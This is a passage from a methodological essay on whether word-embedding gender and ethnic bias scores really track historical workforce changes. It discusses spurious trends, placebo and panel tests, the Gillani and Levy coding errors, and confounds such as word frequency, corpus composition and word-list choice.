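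For the bias scores, differencing leaves eight changes, and it amplifies measurement noise. Suppose that the true average score follows the workforce exactly, and that its change per decade has a standard deviation of 0.005. Suppose also that each measured score has an independent error with the same standard deviation. A change is the difference between two measured scores, so it contains two errors:

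variance of the measured change = 0.005² + 2 × 0.005²

Two-thirds of the variation in the measured changes is now noise. The expected correlation with the workforce changes is √(1/3), or about 0.58, even though the real link is perfect. With eight data points, a correlation needs to be above 0.71 to be significant.

Comparing changes is also more sensitive to timing than comparing levels. If books respond to changes in employment ten years late, the levels may still correlate highly, but the changes within the same decade may not. Ventosa-Santaulària notes that some economists objected to routine differencing because it discards information about slow movements. Granger and Newbold did not consider it a cure-all, and recommended analysing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. A researcher with nine decades of data could at least report both, which would show how much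 of the match depends on the trend.

### Testing for a stable gap

Economists call two series cointegrated if each wanders without limit but some combination of them, such as their difference, keeps returning to a fixed level, so that the two are tied together in the long run. Ventosa-Santaulària calls cointegration an extremely important exception to the rule that regressions between drifting series are unreliable.

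Johansen gives the example of interest rates in Australia and the United States from 1972 to 1991. Both drifted, but the gap between them kept returning to about three percentage points. When the gap moved away from that level, Australian rates corrected about 17 per cent of the deviation each quarter, while American rates did not respond noticeably. Although the link was real, the simple correlation between the two rates was only 0.60, lower than many spurious correlations.

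If the bias scores and workforce figures were cointegrated, the average score would tend to move back toward the workforce figures whenever it rose too far above them. That would be much better evidence of a link than both series rising, because the gap between unrelated trends doesn't tend to shrink after it widens.

But Johansen's model used 77 quarters and three lags, so it predicted each rate from both rates in the previous three quarters. With nine decades, three lags leave six observations, fewer than the seven unknowns in each equation (six coefficients and a constant). A model with one lag is possible, but with eight observations it would have little chance of distinguishing a stable gap from a drifting one. Yearly embeddings could help by giving more chances to see whether the gap closes again, though they would not make the plain correlation more trustworthy.

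### Unrelated series as placebos

A simpler check is to see how often unrelated series match equally well. One version keeps the workforce figures and replaces the job words with words for furniture, weather or tools. If the gender scores of these words also correlate at around 0.9 with women's share of jobs, the match for job words is weak evidence of a specific link to jobs. Another version keeps the bias scores and replaces the workforce figures with another quantity that grew over the century, such as the number of telephones.

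Placebo words can reveal a drift that affects the whole embedding, and placebo statistics can reveal that any rising series would have matched. In both cases, one can rank the real correlation among the placebo correlations. If 29 of 99 placebos do at least as well as the real series, the equivalent of a p-value is (29 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.30.

Placebos need to be about as smooth as the series they replace, since a jagged series is easier to outperform. Truly unrelated series are also hard to find. For example, the spread of telephones created jobs for women as switchboard operators, and words for furniture may have shifted because homes and families changed. And 99 word lists scored in the same nine embeddings are not 99 independent trials, because any peculiarity in the 1950s text may affect all of them.

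*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a related method, which compares the real match with the matches found after shifting one series in time. The test requires at least one series to be stationary, meaning that its behaviour does not change over time, and a series with a trend is not stationary. Nine decades also allow too few shifts. Moving one series by up to two decades either way gives five versions, including the unshifted one, with five overlapping decades in each. Even if the unshifted version matched best, that result would be expected by chance at least one time in five.

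### Following many occupations at once

Garg and colleagues had about 70 occupations in each of nine decades, but the trend chart averages them into nine points, which discards most of the data. A panel analysis, such as Jiang's, tracks each occupation separately to test whether the jobs that gained more women than average also moved more than average towards the women's words.

A made-up example with two occupations and two dates shows how the answer can differ from that of a trend chart.

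| | Rise in women's share | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 40 points | 0.030 |
| Carpenters | 0 points | 0.020 |
| Average of the two | 20 points | 0.025 |
| Bank tellers minus carpenters | 40 points | 0.010 |

In the averages, the score rises by 0.00125 for each percentage point of women. But the carpenters' score rose by 0.020 while their share of women stayed the same, so something other than the workforce must have raised it. If that influence was the same for bank tellers, only 0.010 of their rise can be attributed to the change in their workforce. That is 0.00025 per point, a fifth of the estimate from the averages. If the tellers' score had also risen by only 0.020, the average score and the average share of women would still have risen together, but the panel would show no relation between them.

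With many occupations and decades, a regression like Jiang's makes all these comparisons at once by including a term for each occupation and each decade. The number of observations can still overstate the evidence, because the data cover the same occupations repeatedly. Researchers usually handle this by treating each occupation's whole history as a single unit when they calculate the margin of error. Garg and colleagues' occupations would give about 70 units. The effective number would be lower if related jobs such as nurse and midwife move together, but still far higher than nine points.

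The decade terms in a panel also remove any real change in attitudes that affects all jobs equally, along with artefacts that do the same. If Americans came to see every occupation as more suitable for women, and books reflected this, the decade terms would remove that change just as they remove a change in the mix of texts. A panel can therefore support the claim that scores respond to changes in particular jobs, but it cannot show how much of the overall rise is genuine. It also does not remove influences that happen to be strongest in the jobs women entered, such as a new genre of office novels about female typists.

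### What a failed test means

A link that disappears after detrending or differencing may still be real. In the earlier example, where a perfect link had an expected correlation of 0.58 after differencing, a test with eight changes would detect it only about three times in ten. In the other seven, the result would be "not significant", as it usually is for unrelated series. The same caution applies to the separate tests of the 18 Japanese occupations. Reporting the estimate with its margin of error is better because it would show that the data are compatible with both a strong link and no link.

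Removing the trend can also remove the effect a researcher wants to study. Women's entry into paid work was a long trend, and if it changed how people wrote about jobs, much of that change would be a long trend too. A test that uses only departures from the trend leaves out most of that history.

In philosophy, the principle of the common cause holds that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or a third thing causes both. Johansen recounts a proposed counterexample from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rise over time with no causal connection. The economist Kevin Hoover replied that this correlation is spurious because both series trend, so the principle does not apply to it.

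Unlike bread prices and sea levels, women's employment and the language of books could plausibly be connected. Writers could see who worked in offices and hospitals, and longer schooling for girls or new laws could have changed both employment and writing. A shared trend may well come from such causes, but a plausible story is not enough, since Yule's enthusiast also offered a common cause. The case for a real link is better here because the single-decade snapshots and Jiang's panel both support it without depending on the shared trend.

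Phillips later argued in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that a regression between independent trending series can still be a valid representation of the data. In this sense, women's share of jobs can describe the path of the bias scores well, much as a curve fitted to the dates would, whether or not employment influenced the text.

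## Can a faulty model pass the same check?

A faulty model has passed this check at least once. In June 2019, Gillani and Levy published scores that matched the American workforce trends about as closely as those of Garg and colleagues did. They later found that their code had been looking up the wrong words. The charts described earlier come from their corrected version, in which they judged the match by eye instead of giving correlation coefficients as they had in the original.

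### One model for nine decades

Instead of a separate embedding for each decade, Gillani and Levy trained one model on the whole corpus. Each word has a vector shared by all decades, plus an adjustment, called an offset, for each decade:

vector of word w in decade t = γ(w) + β(w, t)

The shared vector γ and the offset β each have 100 numbers. In training, the program predicts a missing word from the combined vectors of the words around it. If a word is rare in the 1930s, its vector for that decade can still reflect how writers used it at other times.

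To validate the model, they used the word lists and formula of Garg and colleagues to compute scores for 1910 to 1990, then correlated the scores with workforce data. They ran the same correlation on the scores that Garg and colleagues had published.

| Workforce data | Original scores of Gillani and Levy | Scores of Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | r = 0.80 (p = 0.01) | r = 0.81 (p < 0.01) |
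| Asian workers relative to White workers | r = 0.84 (p < 0.01) | r = 0.79 (p = 0.01) |

The paper describes these as correlations between changes in the scores and changes in the workforce. But the p-values fit a correlation between the levels in nine decades. A correlation of 0.80 across eight decade-to-decade changes would give a p-value of about 0.02. The coefficients therefore include the trend that the scores and the workforce share.

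The new model's lines were also smoother, and Gillani and Levy thought this might mean it was the more general model. They then applied it to a month of American talk radio to measure how strongly speakers associated refugees with "outsider" adjectives such as "frightening" and "illegal". The daily scores rose around a major news story about refugee funding, then fell. Separate embeddings for each day gave jagged scores without this pattern, and Gillani and Levy concluded that the new model was particularly valuable when data are sparse.

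### What the code computed

Gillani and Levy noticed the first error when they reused the code for another project. In 2020 they published a corrected paper with a detailed list of mistakes, which they said "invalidate the results" of the original. Four of the mistakes affected the scores directly.

One error was in how the code averaged the word vectors for each group. Suppose "she" is (0, 1) and "her" is (0.2, 0.8). Their average should be (0.1, 0.9), but the code averaged all four entries and returned the single number 0.5. The software then subtracted 0.5 from every entry of a job word's vector and gave no error message.

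Some algebra shows how much this destroys. Let m₁ and m₂ be the single numbers for the two groups and d the number of entries in the job word's vector w. Then

‖w − m₁‖² − ‖w − m₂‖² = d(m₁² − m₂²) − 2(m₁ − m₂) × (sum of the entries of w)

Here the result depends on the job word only through the sum of its vector's entries. (The actual score uses unsquared distances, so it also depends on the vector's length.) Rotating the embedding would change that sum without changing any relation between words, so the sum cannot show whether writers use "nurse" in the same contexts as "she".

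The code also joined each word's shared vector and offset end to end instead of adding them, because that is what a plus sign does to two lists in the programming language Python. As a result, every word had 200 numbers instead of 100. For example, a shared vector of (0.30, 0.10) and an offset of (0.02, −0.01) should add up to (0.32, 0.09), but the code produced (0.30, 0.10, 0.02, −0.01).

The wrong look-ups came from a mismatch with *paragraph-vectors*, the open-source program on which the model was built. The program carries a warning that it is at an early stage of development. In training, it stored each word's vector one place lower than the word's number in the dictionary, but Gillani and Levy used the dictionary number unchanged. A request for "nurse" therefore returned the vector of the next word in the list. A request for a word missing from the vocabulary also returned an incorrect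 vector, instead of causing an error.

Finally, they did not scale the vectors to length 1, although Garg and colleagues had. In the earlier toy embedding, "nurse" scores +0.26, on the women's side. If "she" were three times as long, at (0, 3), its distance from "nurse" would grow from 0.63 to 2.28. The score would fall to −1.39, on the men's side, even though the angles between the vectors had not changed.

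The corrected version also trains on passages in random order instead of working through the corpus from start to finish. It penalizes large numbers much less, and only in the offsets. Gillani and Levy found that changing the penalty made the model much better at identifying similar words. Because so many changes were made together, comparing the two versions cannot show how much damage each mistake did.

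### How standardising hid the wrong signs

In most decades, the faulty scores put job words closer to women's words than to men's, and closer to Asian surnames than to White ones. Garg and colleagues' scores and the workforce figures both show the opposite. The charts did not show this discrepancy because Gillani and Levy had standardised every series.

The made-up series below have different signs and very different sizes, but they are identical once standardised.

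| | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage difference | −70 | −50 | −30 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Sound scores | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Faulty scores | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |

The three lines would coincide on a chart. Subtracting the mean removes the sign of the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their size. This leaves only the shape of each line, including whether it rises or falls.

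A correlation coefficient has the same limitation, because it is calculated from standardised values:

r = Σ (standardised x × standardised y) / (n − 1)

In the table, r is exactly 1 for every pair of series. Reporting coefficients alongside the charts therefore did not protect against this kind of error, but listing the nine raw scores would have.

### Did the scores follow word frequency?

Gillani and Levy say they don't know why the faulty scores matched so well. Their main suggestion is that the scores reflected how often words occurred. They cite Schakel and Wilson (2015), who found in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* that a word's vector tends to get longer as the word becomes more frequent, provided its contexts stay similar. Vector length affects the scores if the vectors aren't scaled.

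As evidence, they report that the total frequency of the 75 job words in each decade had a correlation of 0.63 with the gender scores but only 0.21 with the Asian–White scores. These correlations give the explanation limited support. If the scores were linked to the workforce only through total frequency, then, apart from chance variation, their correlation with the workforce could not exceed 0.63 for women or 0.21 for Asian workers, but the reported values were 0.80 and 0.84.

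Gillani and Levy also name eleven individual words, including "judge", "teacher" and "nurse", whose frequencies had correlations of at least 0.7 with the Asian–White scores. But if the decades were independent, one or two of 75 words would reach 0.7 by chance, and shared trends would produce many more. Like the original validation, the diagnosis relies on correlations across nine decades, and they advise taking these figures "with a grain of salt".

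Gillani and Levy point out that the program sorts its vocabulary by frequency, so the next word in the list is about as common as the intended one. This explains why the wrong vector would have a similar length overall, but not why scores based on the wrong words would follow a similar trend, because two words that are equally common in the whole corpus can peak in different decades.

The original talk-radio paper reported a correlation of 0.56 between the daily bias scores and the number of mentions of "refugee", and suggested that additional discussion of refugees tended to be biased against them. In the corrected version, Gillani and Levy explain that the word was "refugees" and that the scores may have followed the length of its vector. None of the other six words they used for refugees and migrants had a correlation of this size.

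The other suggestion is chance. Gillani and Levy note that spurious correlations were possible with only nine points. Chance and frequency could both have contributed.

### What remained after the correction

In the corrected version, the gender scores still appear to match women's share of the workforce, except in the early decades, when they are too high. The Asian–White scores no longer resemble either the workforce data or the scores of Garg and colleagues. Gillani and Levy standardise the corrected series too, so the charts don't show whether the raw gender scores now have the right sign or a plausible size.

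The faulty model therefore passed both comparisons, while the repaired one passed part of one. The repaired model also has a weakness. When Gillani and Levy listed the words nearest to "war" and "computer" in each decade, "Internet" was among the ten nearest to "computer" in 1910. The separate embeddings that Garg and colleagues used have no vector for "computer" until the 1960s, and the words near "war" change from "Germany" and "allies" in the 1910s to "Vietnam" in the 1970s and "Gulf" and "Iraq" in the 1990s.

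This is probably because the shared vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as the offsets. An offset a tenth as long as the shared vector turns it by less than 6 degrees, so a word's vector points in nearly the same direction in every decade. Gillani and Levy suggest that some Asian surnames were too rare within single decades for their offsets to carry useful information.

The talk-radio results also changed. Both the single model and the separate daily embeddings now gave jagged scores, so the advantage in smoothness had disappeared. Gillani and Levy also removed an analysis of bias by city because it had relied on the stronger validation. They still suggest that the scores might follow the news. They link a low score on 24 August to a story about the suffering of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, and a high score on 25 August to another story about the same group. These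 examples show how easy such matches are to find, and Gillani and Levy acknowledge that the news cycle is not a sufficient standard for evaluating the model.

### How much weight can one case bear?

The look-up error made the original validation close to a placebo test. The code replaced the job words and group words with other words of similar frequency, and the resulting scores still had correlations of 0.80 and 0.84 with the workforce data. Scores can therefore correlate highly with workforce data across nine decades even when they contain almost no information about the words they are supposed to measure.

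One case cannot show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to break many models on purpose and count how many still passed. That rate matters because a pass is stronger evidence when sound models pass much more often than broken ones. If 90 per cent of sound models passed and 45 per cent of broken ones did, a pass would only double the odds that a model was sound.

The case does not show that Garg and colleagues' scores are wrong either. They scaled their vectors, compared two versions of the formula, and reported raw scores with the expected sign. They also compared individual jobs with the census within each decade, a check the faulty model would probably have failed. If the score for "nurse" comes from an unrelated word, we have no reason to expect it to reflect the share of nurses who are women.

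### Simple tests that catch such errors

Rereading the code exposed the original mistakes, but basic tests would have shown earlier that something was wrong. Gillani and Levy call their failure to run these tests "a critical oversight". The clearest test is to list the words nearest to a familiar word.

| Word | Text | Nearest words, faulty model | Nearest words, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
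| love | COHA | campaigning, sapporo, pediatric, penmore, rieder | joy, affection, thrilled, envy, delight |
| refugees | Talk radio by day | vein, peoria, lend, chinchilla, broadcasted | migrants, refugee, immigrants, venezuelan, troops |
| economy | Talk radio by city | within, man, pm, those, making | growth, expansion, momentum, economies, pace |

Readers can see from these lists, without statistics, that the faulty model is broken. But the lists average over decades, days or cities, so the corrected model passes even though it places "internet" near "computer" in 1910. That problem is visible only in separate lists for each decade.

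Other tests catch other mistakes:

- Looking at the raw scores before standardising them would have revealed the wrong signs.
- Computing the scores with both distances and cosines would have revealed the unscaled vectors. Gillani and Levy found that the two versions were largely uncorrelated without scaling and almost perfectly correlated with it.
- Working through a tiny example by hand, with two numbers per word, would have revealed both the average that returned a single number and the vectors joined end to end. Lists of nearest words cannot detect the averaging error, because they do not use group averages.

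Some researchers run such tests before they measure anything. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023) describes training embeddings five times on a set of historical newspapers and checking how far each word's 20 nearest neighbours overlap between runs. A model with the look-up error could pass that test, since a program that makes the same mistake every time gives consistent results. The paper also describes checking whether misspelt words, which are common in the newspapers, are among the five nearest neighbours of the correct spelling. A model that returned the wrong word's vector would be unlikely to pass this second test.

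*A Timely Intervention* applies a more demanding test, comparing four ways of training embeddings over time with human assessments of how American newspapers discussed equality across 161 years. One method matches the assessments clearly better than the others. Human readings of the same texts are a more direct check than census figures because they concern what the newspapers said.

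## What besides social change can move the scores?

Gillani and Levy suspected that the scores from their faulty code had tracked word frequency. Word frequency can also move scores when the code works as intended. So can a shift that affects every word in an embedding, a change in who writes the books, a change in corpus size, and the choice of words to represent a group. All of these can trend over a century, as women's employment did.

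### Rare names and unpleasant words

The best evidence on frequency comes from a comparison of American cities. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used 1.12 billion Twitter posts from 214 metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding on posts from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 posts from each. They ran WEAT on each area's embedding, using Black and White names and pleasant and unpleasant words. A high score means Black names lie closer to the unpleasant words.

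They then related the scores to five outside measures. Implicit bias comes from online Implicit Association Tests, and explicit bias from ratings of how warmly people feel towards each group. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from surveys of White residents. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure changes when the WEAT score is one standard deviation higher.

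| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Poverty, education, region and similar | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

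All five relations are significant without controls and with the standard controls, but none is significant after controlling for how often Black names occur relative to White names. Even before that control is added, three of the five have an unexpected sign, since areas with more racial resentment have less anti-Black bias in their embeddings.

Van Loon and colleagues explain the pattern by two known regularities. Embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and people use negative words less often than positive ones. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about people who have it. In areas where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so those areas get high scores.

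Their claim that name frequency explains all the correlations is a little too strong. The coefficient for segregation shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, and with 214 areas the margin of error is about ±0.13. The result for implicit bias is clearer, and it is also the one a researcher would most likely have published as a successful validation.

Changes in word frequency could also affect the Asian and Hispanic trends in the COHA embeddings. Immigration may have made surnames like Chen and Garcia more common in print, and that alone could have moved them closer to job titles in the embeddings, whatever the surrounding sentences were about. Gender scores are less vulnerable to this effect because "he" and "she" are among the most common words in every decade.

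Garg and colleagues found some evidence that word frequency has little effect on the gender scores. When they compared the scores of 230 adjectives with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each one was, they included the adjective's word count in the regression. The count had no significant effect in any of four embeddings, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.95. But the test covers only the frequency of adjectives within one decade, not the frequency of the group words, which mattered on Twitter. The published regressions for ethnic scores do not include word counts.

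### Shuffling the decades

A control experiment can show how much of a historical pattern comes from the method. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, took English fiction from Google Books for 1900 to 1999 and shuffled its five-word snippets among the decades. Each shuffled decade contained the same mixture of old and new text, so word meanings could not differ between decades, and any change the embeddings still showed had to be noise.

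They used the shuffled text to test Hamilton and colleagues' finding that common words change their meaning more slowly than rare ones. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. In a regression that allowed for differences between words, frequency accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the real text and 56 per cent in the shuffled text, which left a small real effect.

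The compression step in SVD is part of the reason rarer words appear to change more. In samples that all came from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.295 before compression and −0.793 after it, because compression distorts the vectors of rare words more. Dubossarsky and colleagues got similar results with word2vec.

This experiment measured how far words moved, not whether they moved towards men or women, so it does not show that the bias scores are wrong. A researcher could adapt it to test them by shuffling COHA's text among the decades, keeping each decade's original size, and recomputing the job scores. If the average score still rose from the 1950s to the 1990s, the rise would have to come from the training procedure or the amount of text.

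A flat line would be harder to interpret, because shuffling spreads surnames, authors and subjects evenly over the decades along with old attitudes. That result could rule out the procedure as the cause of the trend in the real text without showing that changing stereotypes caused it. Garg and colleagues do not report such a test.

### A shift that reaches every word

In the pooled model of Garg and colleagues, about 70 per cent of the rise in the average job score since the 1950s came from the decade terms rather than the workforce. The distance formula suggests one way this could happen. Besides the cosines, a job's score depends on the difference between the squared lengths of the two averaged group vectors. This difference is the same for every word, so if it changes from one decade to the next, the scores of "nurse", "engineer" and even words that aren't jobs, such as "gravel", all move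 in the same direction.

A group's average vector g is shorter when its words are more scattered. The variance of the group's vectors, summed over all 300 numbers, equals 1 − ‖g‖². If women's words became more scattered relative to men's while the average cosines stayed the same, every job would appear to move towards women.

Garg and colleagues checked the scatter. A chart in their appendix shows the variance of each group's word vectors, averaged over the numbers in a vector. They describe it as relatively steady, with possible small decreases as the datasets grow, and conclude that the quality of the group vectors cannot explain the trends. The chart is reasonable evidence about quality in the ordinary sense, but it is too coarse to rule out a common shift.

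The decade terms rise by 0.0228 between the 1950s and the 1990s. The distances from a job word to the two group vectors are probably about 1.1 each, so to produce that rise, the gap between the groups' squared lengths would have to change by 0.0228 × 2.2, or about 0.05. Spread over 300 numbers, that is a change of 0.00017 in the variance gap between men's and women's words. The chart's axis runs from 0 to 0.0025, so a change large enough to produce the entire rise would take up about a fifteenth of its height, and a reader could easily call the lines steady.

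The close match between distance and cosine scores is no evidence against this problem, because Garg and colleagues calculated each correlation across the words of a single embedding, and shifting every word's score by the same amount does not change a correlation. Comparing the average distance and cosine scores decade by decade would be more useful, because the cosine score does not contain ‖g‖².

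The cosine score can still shift for all words together. Word vectors in an embedding often share a component in one direction. If the vectors for women's words come to point more in that direction than those for men's words, the cosine score of every word rises.

A researcher could detect both kinds of shift by scoring random words, for example 1,000 that are unrelated to jobs but about as frequent as the job words. Subtracting their average from the job words' average in each decade would estimate how much of the rise is specific to jobs, which the placebo correlations described earlier do not. The control would add little noise, because if single words vary by about 0.03, the average of 1,000 words has a standard error of about 0.001, compared with 0.004 for 70 job words.

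### The adjectives moved too

Garg and colleagues did not score random words, but their adjective regressions contain a rough substitute. The constant in each regression is the score predicted for an adjective at the zero point of the raters' scale. The difference between the 1970s and 1990s constants shows how much adjectives as a whole moved towards women. The job figures below are the changes in the decade terms, which control for changes in the workforce.

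| Method | Rise for job words, 1970s to 1990s | Rise for adjectives, 1970s to 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.0052 | 0.0055 |
| SVD | 0.0177 | 0.0183 |

The figures match closely under both methods, even though the rise is much larger with SVD. Such a close match is partly luck, because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.004 or more. Still, the simplest explanation is that whatever raised the job scores more than the change in the workforce would explain also raised the scores of words like "stubborn" and "cheerful".

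This does not prove that the shift is an artefact, because writers may have begun to describe women in more varied ways, which would affect adjectives as well as jobs. Personality adjectives are a weaker control than words for rocks or weather because they also describe people. The adjective regressions cover only the two decades with surveys, so they leave out the rise between the 1960s and the 1970s.

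Adjectives about competence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", moved towards women by about 0.005 per decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, which Garg and colleagues present as encouraging. The decade terms for jobs rose at the same average rate over those years, so the change may not be specific to competence.

Words about physical appearance, used as a comparison, showed no significant trend. This is not evidence against a shift common to all words, because the two lists' trends do not clearly differ. The appearance words rose by about 0.002 per decade, and the gap between the two rates is only about 1.1 standard errors.

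### Who wrote the books that survive

An average over a decade's text can change because writers change their minds or because different people do the writing. Sakai and colleagues could examine some of this using the metadata for the Japanese books they used. They took 1,000 author names from each year and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, infer whether each was a man's or a woman's. The model was right about 94 per cent of the time on lists of names with known gender.

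The share of authors inferred to be men was highest in 1944, at 92 per cent, and lowest in 1998, at 66 per cent. Women's share declined gradually before the war and grew in the later decades. The scores for work and politics words followed a similar path, falling until about 1945 and then rising.

The score for work words rose by about 0.008 between 1946 and 1998, while women's share of authors rose by as much as 26 percentage points. If the score for a whole year is roughly a weighted average of the scores for books by women and by men, a constant gap of about 0.03 (0.008 / 0.26) between the two groups would produce the whole rise, even if neither changed how it wrote. That gap is large compared with the average score for home words, which was only 0.007. The change in authorship could well have contributed to the rise, but it probably does not account for all of it.

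More women publishing books is also a social change, but the scores are supposed to measure a different one, the change in men's and women's beliefs about work.

A change in subject matter could also move the scores. Nationalist and military publications expanded in the 1930s, and the word lists include terms that were tied to male authority, such as "imperial decree" and "manufacturing industry". Sakai and colleagues note that more text of this kind would "mechanically" lower the measured association with women, and that embeddings alone cannot separate this effect from the suppression of women's organisations at the time.

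They consider changes in genre an unlikely explanation because the ranking of ten book genres hardly changed from one year to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.966. But swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give about the same correlation (0.964), and changes of that size can accumulate over the years. Comparing 1900 directly with 1998 would be a better test. The metadata also cover only the books, although the embeddings were trained on magazines as well.

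COHA keeps its mix of genres stable, which protects it against the crudest changes in the corpus's makeup, but it does not balance the authors' gender or the subjects within each genre. If magazines shifted from covering farming to covering office life, the genre proportions would stay the same, but the words found near "she" could change.

### More text, better vectors

The amount of surviving text also changes over time. Sakai and colleagues compared how close pairs of words were in the Japanese embeddings with human ratings of how similar or related the words were. The average correlations were 0.416 for similarity and 0.500 for relatedness, and they were higher in years with more text. The researchers excluded 1999 and found no lasting decline in the years before it.

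The amount of Japanese text falls sharply from about 1970, because copyright limited which later works could be digitised. The work scores rose fastest during an overlapping period. Less text makes the vectors noisier, and random noise would tend to pull scores towards zero. Work and politics words mostly score on the men's side, so noise would make them appear to move towards women. But home words, which score on the women's side, also rose in the later years, and a shift common to all words fits that better than noise does.

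Word counts in COHA generally increase over the century, so noise would have pulled the early scores towards zero, and better vectors would have moved the later ones away from it. But the average moved towards zero after the 1950s. On this reasoning, the growth of the corpus is more likely to have hidden part of the trend than to have created it.

Training settings can change the size of scores even when the text stays the same. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained embeddings with different numbers of entries per vector on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. The average gender bias of job words shrank as the number of entries grew, but the ranking of jobs by bias stayed nearly the same once the vectors had at least 128 entries.

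They also measured the similarity of 1,000 random pairs of words and found that it shrank in the same way. The fall in bias therefore seems to reflect mostly a general drop in word similarity, rather than a change specific to gender. All nine COHA embeddings have 300 entries per vector, so the number of entries cannot have produced their trend. But anything else that changes how similar words are overall, perhaps including the amount of text, could have the same effect. Dividing each decade's scores by the typical similarity of random pairs would be a simple precaution.

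Unequal word frequencies add to the problem in small corpora. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, point out that bias tests treat all vectors as equally good, although rare words have worse vectors and words for men often appear more often than words for women. They studied 500,000 American news articles from outlets across the political spectrum. Psychological research predicts certain differences in bias between these outlets, but standard embeddings did not match the predictions well. Methods designed for small corpora or rare words matched them better, but not fully.

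Garg and colleagues repeated their analysis with SVD, which does not carry vectors over from one decade to the next, and got similar results. This is the best reply to worries about training, because it rules out carried-over vectors as the explanation for the trend. It cannot rule out causes that the two methods share, including the text, the word lists and the distance formula.

### The choice of words

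The choice of group words can greatly affect the score for a single date. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. To test the effect of word choice, they measured how close each of six lists meant to represent women was to words for unpleasantness.

The lists gave consistent results in an embedding trained on reviews of romance novels, but their results varied widely in one trained on reviews of history books and biographies. The training texts had about 25 million and 14 million words, respectively, similar to an average decade of COHA. van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and reproduced most of the findings, including this inconsistency between lists.

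Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well an embedding separates two lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of male and female relatives scored 0.909. The Asian and Chinese surname lists of Garg and colleagues share many names, so their low score of 0.110 is unsurprising. Lists of Black and White surnames, both containing Harris and Robinson, scored 0.050.

Researchers use the same word list in every decade, so a poor list creates a trend only if the use of its words changes. Garg and colleagues converted all words to lowercase, so the vectors for Asian surnames on their list, such as "shah", "khan" and "hong", also reflect text about the Shah of Iran, Genghis Khan and Hong Kong. News about Iran before the 1979 revolution could therefore have moved the scores for Asian Americans.

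Randomness in training seems to be a smaller problem. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings on the same text with different random starting points and scored several word lists, including the 76 occupations of Garg and colleagues. Most words got similar scores each time. Unreliable scores were rare, though about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among frequent words. All their corpora had at least 137 million words, several times more than a COHA decade, so the COHA scores may be less stable.

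The choice of formula mattered more. Du and colleagues compared the cosine score with two alternatives, one that does not scale the job word's vector to length 1 and one that counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards men or women. Across words, scores from the different formulas had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. But for most individual words, the formulas agreed poorly on which pairs of gender words showed more bias. The effect of changing the gender words can therefore depend on the formula.

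Resampling the word lists, as Garg and colleagues did with the jobs, gives some protection. Sakai and colleagues resampled both the subject words and the gender words 1,000 times per year, and the intervals were too narrow to see on their chart. As they acknowledge, this only tests variations on the lists they chose. A different but equally sensible list could still give another result, and resampling cannot correct a shift that affects every word.

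### Would counting pronouns do as well?

The ratio of "she", "her" and "herself" to "he", "him" and "himself" is a much simpler measure than an embedding score, and it might follow women's employment just as well. If women appear more often in print as they enter public life, this ratio should rise during the same decades as their share of jobs.

The Twitter study shows why such a baseline is useful. A plain count of names accounted for most of the implicit bias that the embeddings had seemed to reveal. Likewise, in the school textbooks studied by Crawfurd and colleagues, the female share of gendered words was related to women's rights, while the pattern in the embeddings was less clear.

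Garg and colleagues do not report a pronoun baseline. How often "she" occurs does not directly affect their scores, because they scale every vector to length 1, but an indirect effect is plausible. When women appear in more kinds of sentences, the words around "she" become more like the words around "he", and the two vectors move closer together. The scores of all words then shrink towards zero, apart from any constant offset. This would reflect a real change in how widely writers mention women, but would provide little evidence about any particular job.

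With only nine decades of data, a regression could hardly separate the pronoun ratio from the bias score, since both would probably rise after the 1960s. Comparing jobs is more promising. In every decade, the embeddings can distinguish nurses from engineers to some extent, which a single pronoun ratio per decade cannot do.

A fairer baseline would count the pronouns within a few words of each job title. For common jobs this might work as well as an embedding, and it is easier to check because a reader can look up the sentences. For rare jobs it would be very imprecise. If "statistician" had a gendered pronoun nearby only ten times in a decade of text, and seven of them were "he", the 95 per cent interval for the true share of "he" would run from about 35 to 93 per cent.

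An embedding can do better in such cases because it also uses the other words around "statistician" and how they overlap with the words around "he" and "she". But this indirect evidence also lets word frequency, common shifts and second meanings affect the score. To justify their added complexity, bias scores should predict a job's gender makeup better than nearby pronouns do, especially for rare jobs. A researcher could test this with the COHA text and census figures that Garg and colleagues already used.

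## If the scores agree with workforce data, what have they been shown to measure?

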